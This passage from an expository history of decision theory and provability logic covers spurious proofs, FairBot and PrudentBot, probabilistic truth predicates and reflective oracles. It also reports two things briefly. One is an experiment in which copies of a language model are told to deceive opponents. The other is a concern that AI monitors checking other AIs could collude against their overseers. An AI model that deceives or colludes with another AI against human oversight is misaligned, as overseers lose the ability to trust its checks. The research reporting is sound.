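4. Steps 1 to 3 only trace what the programs do, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X", or □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
6. The search program therefore does find a proof, and the agent takes the five.

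The sentence and the search program refer to each other by the usual diagonal device.

Slepnev had rigged the search program, but he warned that a designer could build a bad one by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof that taking the $10 is better must then include the steps of that calculation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on that part of the program, so it stays short. A search that begins with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs might then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended by paying nothing, the same agent would be right to take the $5, but it might do so because of the spurious proof.

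The same problem can arise when an agent estimates probabilities for the conditionals, as Dai had intended, instead of proving them. A commenter on the August 2010 post gave an example in which action 1 pays $1,000 and action 2 pays $5. A malicious estimator assigns 99 per cent to "action 1 pays $1" and 99 per cent to "action 2 pays $5". The agent takes action 2, and both conditionals turn out to be true. A test of how often the estimator favoured true statements would find nothing wrong with it. This is a serious problem for Dai's mathematical intuition module, because the module could be accurate and still lead the agent to choose the worse action.

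Fallenstein pointed out that some agents avoid the problem by never evaluating an action they don't take. The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied in 2013 need only a proof that the chosen action reaches a fixed goal. If the goal is to get at least $7, a sound proof system can't lead such an agent to take the five, because it would have to prove that taking the five yields at least $7, which would be false if the agent took it. But an agent that has a default action and looks for something better is still vulnerable. If its default is to take the ten, it may prove that taking the ten yields $1 and taking the five yields $5, and switch to the five.

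### Playing chicken with the universe

The world program yields a proof that taking the ten pays $10. If the agent's proof system also proves that taking the ten pays $1, together these imply that the agent won't take the ten. Nesov's fix, worked out in April 2011, was to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. The group called this playing chicken with the universe.

In December 2011 Slepnev published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which was based on the rule, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports instantly whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can learn whether a statement has a proof, however long, by asking the oracle about a program that searches for one. The agent then follows three steps, where S is its proof system.

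1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that S proves will follow from it. If some action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

If S proved both that taking the ten pays $10 and that it pays $1, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten under step 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent finds only the genuine payoffs and takes the ten. By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

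As long as S is sound, the agent never uses step 1, but the step prevents S from proving what the agent will do. A proof that the agent takes the ten would also prove that it doesn't take the five, and the agent would then take the five. People outside the system can work out what the agent does, but only by assuming that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself. If S is unsound, the agent might do something terrible because it had proved that it wouldn't.

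Commenters suggested other repairs, and members replied that the list had already discussed them. One was to ignore any conditional whose shortest proof works by showing that the premise is false. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this by altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Another was to give every action a tiny chance of happening at random, so that no action is impossible. In Newcomb's problem this works only if the agent's random choices match those of the predictor's copy of it. If the two randomize independently, an agent that normally takes both boxes will usually find the opaque box empty when it randomly takes only that one, and will conclude that taking both is better. Slepnev thought it unrealistic to expect shared randomness between, for example, the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

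*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a later design without the chicken rule. The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and looks for a proof that some action achieves it. If it finds none, it tries the next highest, and it acts on the first proof it finds. With the two notes, it first looks for a way to get $10, finds a proof that taking the ten achieves this, and takes it without considering whether the ten might pay $1. A sound system cannot prove that taking the five pays $10, because the agent would act on that proof and get $5.

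Slepnev was cautious about how far the halting-oracle model extended. It handled games between two identical programs with identical payoffs. Games between different programs seemed moderately difficult, and for games with unequal payoffs he wrote that "we have no foothold at all".

### When more computing power hurts

Drescher's April 2010 problem, "agent simulates predictor", was one of the problems the model couldn't handle. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, while the predictor can't run the agent's code and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.

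An updateless agent simulates the predictor and learns what it did. The agent then no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the simulation shows. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

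Drescher said he had distilled the problem from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had already discussed. Slepnev published it in May 2011 with Drescher's permission. Some readers thought the problem contradicted itself, because the prediction depends on the choice when one considers the predictor but not when one considers the agent.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, and comparing them shows what goes wrong. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard set theory, which is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. Both agents look for the highest provable payoff first.

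In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a large fixed length. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove what the agent does by writing out every step. ZFC can prove that PA can do this and that PA proves only truths. So the agent proves that it takes one box exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it does. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

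The other version swaps the proof systems, so the predictor now runs the finite search in ZFC and the agent searches all proofs in PA. This time, a proof in PA can include every step of the predictor's search.

- If the predictor filled the opaque box, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If it left the box empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds nothing better, so it takes both.

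ZFC can prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty. A commenter suggested that the agent's choice could be defended because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no basis for trusting the predictor. The commenter was still troubled that PA proves that taking one box pays nothing and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

Another participant in the 2011 discussion asked whether the agent could prove that long calculations would cost it money and act accordingly. An agent that ran the simulation and then ignored the result would succeed, but none of the group's theories contained a rule for ignoring something the agent had proved.

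In March 2012 Slepnev worked out a simpler case, in which the predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished, assumes that it will take both boxes. An agent that can keep track of its own running time can sometimes find the right proof before the deadline. But it always misses the deadline if N is a large number with no short description. The proof then has to contain N written out in full, which takes about as many symbols as N has digits, and trying every possible proof of that length takes more than N steps.

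### UDT2 and what remains open

Dai came up with UDT2 in 2011 as an answer to Drescher's problem, but it became public only when Slepnev described it in September 2013. Dai described it himself in a comment the following January. A UDT2 agent ignores its observations and some of its own calculations when it chooses a policy. Before it simulates the predictor, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, but it can work out that a policy of taking one box would lead the predictor to fill it. It adopts that policy and keeps to it whatever the simulation later shows.

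The agent still has to decide how early to choose, because it may learn what the predictor did if it does more mathematics first. Dai never published a complete version. In a 2019 discussion, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, he wrote that he thought UDT2 did better on the problem than UDT1.1 but wasn't as elegant as he had hoped.

Participants debated whether a decision theory should have to solve the problem at all. The payoff depends on how much computing the agent does as well as on what it chooses, so the guarantee Yudkowsky had claimed does not cover it. One participant had defined three classes of fair problem for updateless agents, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic. None covered ordinary programs, and he called finding one that did an open question. Another participant argued that the problem becomes fair if it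 is repeated and the predictor learns from earlier rounds, because then only the agent's policy matters. Dai saw little use in defining fairness here and preferred to look for the theory with the best trade-offs over the problems that AIs will actually face.

The five-and-ten problem is closer to being solved. Either the chicken rule or the descending search removes the spurious proofs for an idealised agent with a sound proof system, in problems where every action has an easily provable payoff. Later work in provability logic also removed the need for the oracle by using a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. But no comparable fix exists for agents that rely on probabilities, which a designer would need in a world too complicated for proofs.

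Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible. An example is a conditional that begins "If this program returned 2" when the program provably returns 1. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that a decision theory for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about needs an account of such conditionals. They examined one approach based on graphs, like Yudkowsky's, and one based on proof search, like Slepnev's. Neither became a general method. Functional decision theory also relies on counterpossibles, but Schwarz noted in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it provides no way to evaluate them.

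## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem led Slepnev's agent to take $5 instead of $10, but it also lets two differently written programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Slepnev found an argument for this in 2010. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues began developing it into a general theory at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and presented the theory in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

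In their version of the game, two people each write a program. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" (stay silent) or "defect" (confess). The two people then serve the sentences used earlier. Each serves one year if both programs cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one program defects, the person who wrote it serves no time and the other person serves eight years.

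### Cooperating only with a copy

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as computer programs could exchange code before a game, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the same decade, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

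In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. If you and your opponent both submit CliqueBot, you each serve one year. If you submit anything else, your opponent's CliqueBot defects and you serve at least five, so neither of you can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, but in the ordinary game mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

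This cooperation is fragile because two CliqueBots defect against each other if one author adds a comment or uses another programming language. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. An author could list other acceptable programs, but would have to identify them in advance. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is more flexible, but two programs that both try this will simulate each other forever.

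Slepnev wanted cooperation between programs as different as a human-made AI and an alien one. In the post *AI cooperation in practice*, he described two programs that each search for a proof that they return the same value, and cooperate if they find one. He had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that his proof that the two programs cooperate was probably wrong or incomplete. The 2014 paper uses a simpler rule, which *Is there only one FairBot?* describes as logically equivalent to his.

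### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, each one's move depends on what PA can prove about the other's, so it isn't obvious whether they will both cooperate or both defect.

Suppose that two people have written FairBot differently. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

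1. □B → A, and □A → B. (This is how the two programs work.)
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). (Combine lines 1 and 2.)
4. A and B. (Apply Löb's theorem to line 3.)

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates too.

The apparent circle is harmless because neither program has to wait for the other's decision. FairBot checks possible proofs one by one, without running its opponent. One reader of Slepnev's post expected his program to keep trying to compute its own output until it ran out of steps. That would happen to a program that simulated itself, but not to one that only checks proofs. Line 3 describes only what the programs would do if a proof existed, which anyone can confirm by reading their code, so it doesn't assume that they cooperate.

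The same argument does not show that they defect, because PA can't prove "if it is provable that both defect, then both defect". A FairBot defects only if PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. Even assuming a proof that both defect, PA can't conclude that there is no proof that they cooperate, because it can't prove its own consistency.

The two FairBots can use different proof systems. If one uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems include everything used in the argument. For this game, FairBot also stops the regress that had troubled Yudkowsky in 2009, in which each agent must first work out what the other will do.

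### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot's author then serves one year, but would have gone free if FairBot had defected. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious fault, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being anyone's partner. They gave the facetious example of a person with a cold who would prefer to stay at home and infect no one. The virus could mutate into something much worse, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

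PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.)

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA+1 does, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot passes its own test for the same reason. Once an opponent has passed, PrudentBot treats it as FairBot would, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies again.

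The table shows the outcome of each match and the sentence for the author of the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate: 1 year | both defect: 5 years | both cooperate: 1 year | both cooperate: 1 year |
| PrudentBot | only CooperateBot cooperates: 0 years | both defect: 5 years | both cooperate: 1 year | both cooperate: 1 year |

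Barasz and colleagues placed these programs in a class they called *modal agents*. A modal agent's choice depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Each modal agent corresponds to a formula in GL, the logic of provability, so a computer can work out the result of a match without searching for proofs. The group found PrudentBot only after two of its members had written a program that does this.

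They also proved that PrudentBot needs something like its second test. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates in return, as CooperateBot does with everyone. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

### Unexploitable, but not the best

A program is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable if everything PA proves is true, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. DefectBot is unexploitable too, so the property is interesting only in a program that also cooperates with some opponents.

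No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. This remains true even without opponents that react to a program's text. TrollBot, a modal agent, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. A player who submits PrudentBot against TrollBot serves five years in prison, while one who submits CooperateBot serves one. Whenever two modal agents differ in how they treat some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

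Some opponents are also too slow for a given modal agent to predict. Barasz and colleagues defined a series of programs called WaitFairBot, which rely on increasingly strong assumptions about PA's consistency before they cooperate. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the later programs in the series. The group thought a TrollBot was unlikely to appear in practice, but couldn't use this to define precisely how PrudentBot is best.

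They also denied that their theorems show intelligent, rational agents will cooperate. The programs have perfectly reliable access to each other's code and may need impossibly long calculations. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to aim for. Slepnev had admitted the same limitation in his halting-oracle model. The paper's list of open problems includes a version of Hanson's pie, in which three agents that know each other's code must agree by majority vote on how to divide a prize.

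### Searches that have to stop

As defined above, FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, and if it never finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, it runs forever and never defects. A real program has to stop at some limit, such as proofs of *k* symbols, and Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't guarantee that the proof of cooperation will fit within that limit. Barasz and colleagues relied on the existence of bounded versions of the theorem. Slepnev had stated one in a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, but left its proof blank.

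In 2016 the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a bounded version that covers a family of statements. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with the limit *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*. Suppose the proof system proves, for every *k* above some threshold, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the system also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above a possibly higher threshold.

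The logarithm appears because one general argument covers every limit. Applying the argument to a particular limit *k* mainly requires writing out *k*, and a limit of a billion symbols takes only ten digits to write. For large *k*, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is therefore short enough for both to find.

Limits on proof length don't revive the argument for defection. PA can prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than any one given limit, but Critch's theorem would require PA to prove this for all large limits at once. That would amount to proving that PA contains no contradiction of any length, which it can't do.

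Critch's result shows that programs that always finish can cooperate without having identical code, but it does not make them practical. If proofs use 20 different symbols, there are 20^*k* strings of length *k* to check. Levine's open problems include how large *k* must be for two FairBots to cooperate, and whether it grows only moderately with the length of their code. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had suggested reducing the computation by having each program send a proof along with its code, so that the other only has to check the proof.

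Programs can also avoid long searches by simulating each other. A program can cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after 20 runs on average. The last one cooperates, so all the others do too. However, DefectBot can exploit the program 5 per cent of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind also cooperate with FairBot and with variants of PrudentBot, so programmers don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

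In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check the theory of bounded searches. AI agents wrote most of the code, which runs to about 159,000 lines. The paper also settled an open question about a match between bounded FairBot and its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Because FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

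Some other matches remain undecided. To predict an opponent that acts because its own search failed, a program needs a proof that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than the program's limit. PrudentBot avoids a similar problem by using a stronger proof system, but a bounded program can only raise its limit. Duclaux and colleagues traced the undecided matches to an open question about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than a given length.

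### Tournaments and experiments

Simple programs did better than sophisticated ones in a source-code tournament that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong in 2013. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, some of the 21 entries were intricate, but the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner was biased towards defecting. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan recalled a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, where many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you". An opponent could include the string and defect anyway. Filan conceded that the trick doesn't quite make sense, but he thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can do little computing.

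Language models can now read such programs and write their own. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, which suggests it was following the logic of the programs and not just recognising famous strategies.

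They then paired copies of the model Kimi K2 and had them write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. Before the next stage, the researchers showed each copy its opponent's last program and let it rewrite its own. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, both in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

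The deceptive copies did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, while in the coin game the pure score-maximisers always won. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on earlier rounds. They often used variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if the players cannot see each other's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about FairBot's kind of cooperation, which works in a single round.

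Duclaux and colleagues studied the single-round game, using eight fixed programs instead of language models. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got −1. Bounded FairBot was the only program that appeared in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and each player submitted it with a probability of at least one ninth. The researchers also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the programs, and all of these populations ended in full cooperation. With one larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did.

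They then gave each program only partial information about which of the eight it faced. A program cooperated if the combined probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with was at or above a set level. With that level at 80 per cent, every population ended in mutual defection when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, and in full cooperation when it removed 48 per cent. With the level at 100 per cent, cooperation required complete information. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the undecided matches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurred when programs had enough information, but there was no single threshold.

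Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger as well as an achievement. Some safety methods use one AI to check another, and these methods fail if the two AIs cooperate against the people relying on them. Barasz and colleagues had looked for ways to help programs cooperate, whereas Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers may need to limit what AIs can learn about one another.

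## Christiano's probabilistic truth predicate, 2012–2013

Löb's theorem helps FairBot cooperate, but it was still an obstacle to an AI approving a successor that relied on the same proof system. In November 2012, five months before the workshop on program cooperation, Christiano brought a new approach to a week-long workshop at the Singularity Institute. No formal system can define truth for its own sentences, but he thought one might be able to describe the probabilities it assigns to them.

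### Tarski's theorem

To trust a successor's proofs in general, an AI has to be able to express the claim "whatever the successor proves is true". For this it needs a formula, True, that applies to the code numbers of sentences and satisfies

True('A') ↔ A

for every sentence A in its language. The quotation marks stand for the code number of A. In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define such a formula for itself. If one could, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence L, the liar, that amounts to "this sentence is not true":

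L ↔ ¬True('L')

But the condition on True also applies to L, so True('L') ↔ L. Together the two lines give L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction.

*Infinitesimally False* describes Tarski's own response, a hierarchy of languages in which each can define truth only for the ones below it. An AI that adopted this solution would have to give each successor a weaker language than its own. Other logicians treated the liar sentence as neither true nor false. According to the excerpts in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his co-authors found this unsatisfying because such a language can't express which of its sentences are undefined. They added that in discussions of self-reference, many properties of interest become undefined along with the paradoxes.

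### The reflection principle

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* starts from a theory T, such as ordinary set theory, and a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P must be *coherent*, meaning that it gives 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction, and that P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). P(φ) can then be read as the chance that φ holds in a randomly chosen complete and consistent account of which sentences hold. P must also give probability 1 to everything T proves.

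The next step is to add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can refer to probabilities. P(φ) is the probability that φ has, and P('φ') is the term for that probability inside the language. So far, the two need not agree, because a coherent P could give probability 1 both to φ and to the sentence "P('φ') is less than 1".

The obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

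*a* < P(φ) < *b* ⇔ P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

In words, the probability of φ lies between *a* and *b* exactly when the system is certain (assigns probability 1) that it does. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that no P meets this requirement. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 1, meaning that the system is not certain of G. If P(G) < 1, the system is certain that P('G') < 1 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the system is certain that P('G') < 1, so P(G) < 1 by the right-to-left half of the requirement.

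Christiano's reflection principle keeps only the left-to-right half:

*a* < P(φ) < *b* ⇒ P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. It follows that if the system assigns any positive probability to *a* ≤ P('φ') ≤ *b*, then P(φ) is between *a* and *b*, endpoints included. The system can therefore state its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it can be wrong about their exact values.

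*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the post that announced the result, adapts the liar paradox into a sentence H: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. If P(H) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that H is true, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) must therefore be exactly 0.3. This causes no contradiction, because the system is certain only that P('H') lies within any given interval around 0.3, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001, however narrow. It assigns a 30 per cent probability to P('H') being very slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent probability to its not being below.

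The error is smaller than any ordinary positive number. A commenter on the post showed this with a sentence K equivalent to P('K') = 0. If P(K) were positive, the system would be certain that it was, and therefore certain that K was false, which would make P(K) 0. So P(K) must be 0, and the system is certain that K is false and that P('K') is greater than 0. It is also certain that P('K') is less than any given positive fraction. It therefore treats P('K') as a positive infinitesimal, although the true value is zero.

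### Why such a P exists

The proof finds a P that describes itself correctly by way of assignments that describe one another.

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T. The set is not empty. It is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member, and it is compact, which rules out sequences that wander off without approaching any member.
2. For any assignment Q in the set, list every true statement of the form *a* < Q(φ) < *b*, and write each one in the language as *a* < P('φ') < *b*.
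3. Let *f*(Q) be the set of all assignments that are certain of everything on Q's list. These assignments describe Q accurately, though their own probabilities may be quite different from Q's.
4. If some P belongs to *f*(P), it is certain of an accurate description of itself, which is what the reflection principle requires.

An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists. The theorem applies if every *f*(Q) is convex and non-empty and *f* respects limits, meaning that when assignments Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q and members of *f*(Q₁), *f*(Q₂), … approach R, R belongs to *f*(Q). The limit condition holds because *f* is defined with strict inequalities. If Q(φ) is strictly between *a* and *b*, then Q₁(φ), Q₂(φ), … eventually are too, so the members of *f*(Q₁), *f*(Q₂), … eventually give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in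 that range, and so does R. The limit condition would fail if *f* required certainty about exact values. For example, if Q₁(φ), Q₂(φ), … were 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, …, the members of *f*(Q₁), *f*(Q₂), … would all give probability 0 to "exactly 0.3", and so would R, but membership in *f*(Q) would require probability 1.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists without providing a way to calculate it. No program could calculate one anyway. One commenter pointed out that a program can't even give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability above one half and every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes a probability below one half. (A computable way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, called logical induction, came from MIRI in 2016.)

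### A day after the scheduled end

Christiano came to the workshop with the idea of getting consistent self-description from a fixed-point theorem. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz then spent the week proving that one version after another either couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that worked. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at more impossibility results if they hadn't hoped to build a reflective agent. He cited the episode as evidence that Friendly AI was a productive source of mathematics in its own right.

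MIRI released the draft in March 2013, and the mathematician John Baez wrote about it within days. One reader noticed that the main theorem as printed was trivial because it covered only sentences that don't mention P, so an assignment of only 0s and 1s would have satisfied it. The proof did establish the stronger claim, and Christiano corrected the theorem's statement. Yudkowsky mentioned early hopes for a set theory in which every property defines a set. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which is contradictory in ordinary logic, would then contain itself with probability one half. He warned that this might well not work out.

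Christiano lectured on the result at Harvard that October. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), he and others had developed it further at a series of MIRI workshops. People came to disagree about whether MIRI had oversold it.

### What an agent still couldn't do

Yudkowsky acknowledged in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle remained. To remove it, the group would need a computable version of P and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

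The system also can't endorse its own reliability in general. It is certain of each instance of the reflection principle, but it assigns probability 0 to the statement that all the instances hold. The sentence G, "I am not certain", shows why it can't be certain of that statement. One can prove from outside the system that P(G) is 1, because if P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and so of G. If the system were certain of the whole principle, it could follow the same argument, conclude that P('G') is 1 and reject G, even though it is already certain of G. This is awkward for an agent choosing a successor, because "my successor's probabilities will be accurate" is also a general statement.

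Another commenter tried to use P in an updateless agent and found a new form of the five-and-ten problem. Let G′ be equivalent to P('G′') < 0.1, so its probability is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G′ is false and nothing if it is true, and option B pays $5. A has an expected value of $9, so the agent should take it. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take B. It then assigns at most an infinitesimal probability to taking A, and the reflection principle does not usefully constrain its beliefs about what would follow from such an improbable event. The agent can consistently believe that G′ would probably be true if it took A. It then values A at less than $5 and takes B.

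Fallenstein found a further difficulty, the *procrastination paradox*, and described it in a short technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. Each agent in an endless line wants someone to press a button eventually, and may leave the job to its successors if it is certain that one of them will do it. Every agent is certain of this, so nobody ever presses the button. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents this as the opposite failure to the Löbian obstacle. In the model that Fallenstein and Soares studied, a naive agent either trusts its successors so freely that it can put off an important task forever, or can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

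### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict one another need only the probabilities of one another's outputs, not a probability for every mathematical sentence. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano adapted the fixed-point idea to this narrower task. Their oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number *p*, and answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

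This freedom at the boundary resolves the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so both answers are permissible. Fallenstein and colleagues used the same generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can handle all such questions at once.

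They used the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Suppose that action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

here 0.375, and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. The method still works when the values depend on other agents that are consulting the same oracle.

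In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always switch. With the oracle, the first player plays heads if the second is more likely than not to play heads, and the second does the reverse. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each player plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium some oracle produces it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post had already sketched this result for Christiano's logic. The commenter added that nobody in the group wanted to end up defending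 defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents do defect in that game, even against a copy of themselves.

Reflective oracles don't prevent procrastination. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press a button unless the oracle gives probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. If that probability were below 1, the current agent would press the button, and the same would be true of every later agent. The oracle therefore has to report that someone will press it, but no particular agent has to do so. One reader found it hard to care about a failure that requires an infinite future. The reply was that a person sees at once that the button must be pressed now, so the formal system lacks something that human reasoning has. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which very late actions make little difference.

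### Later uses

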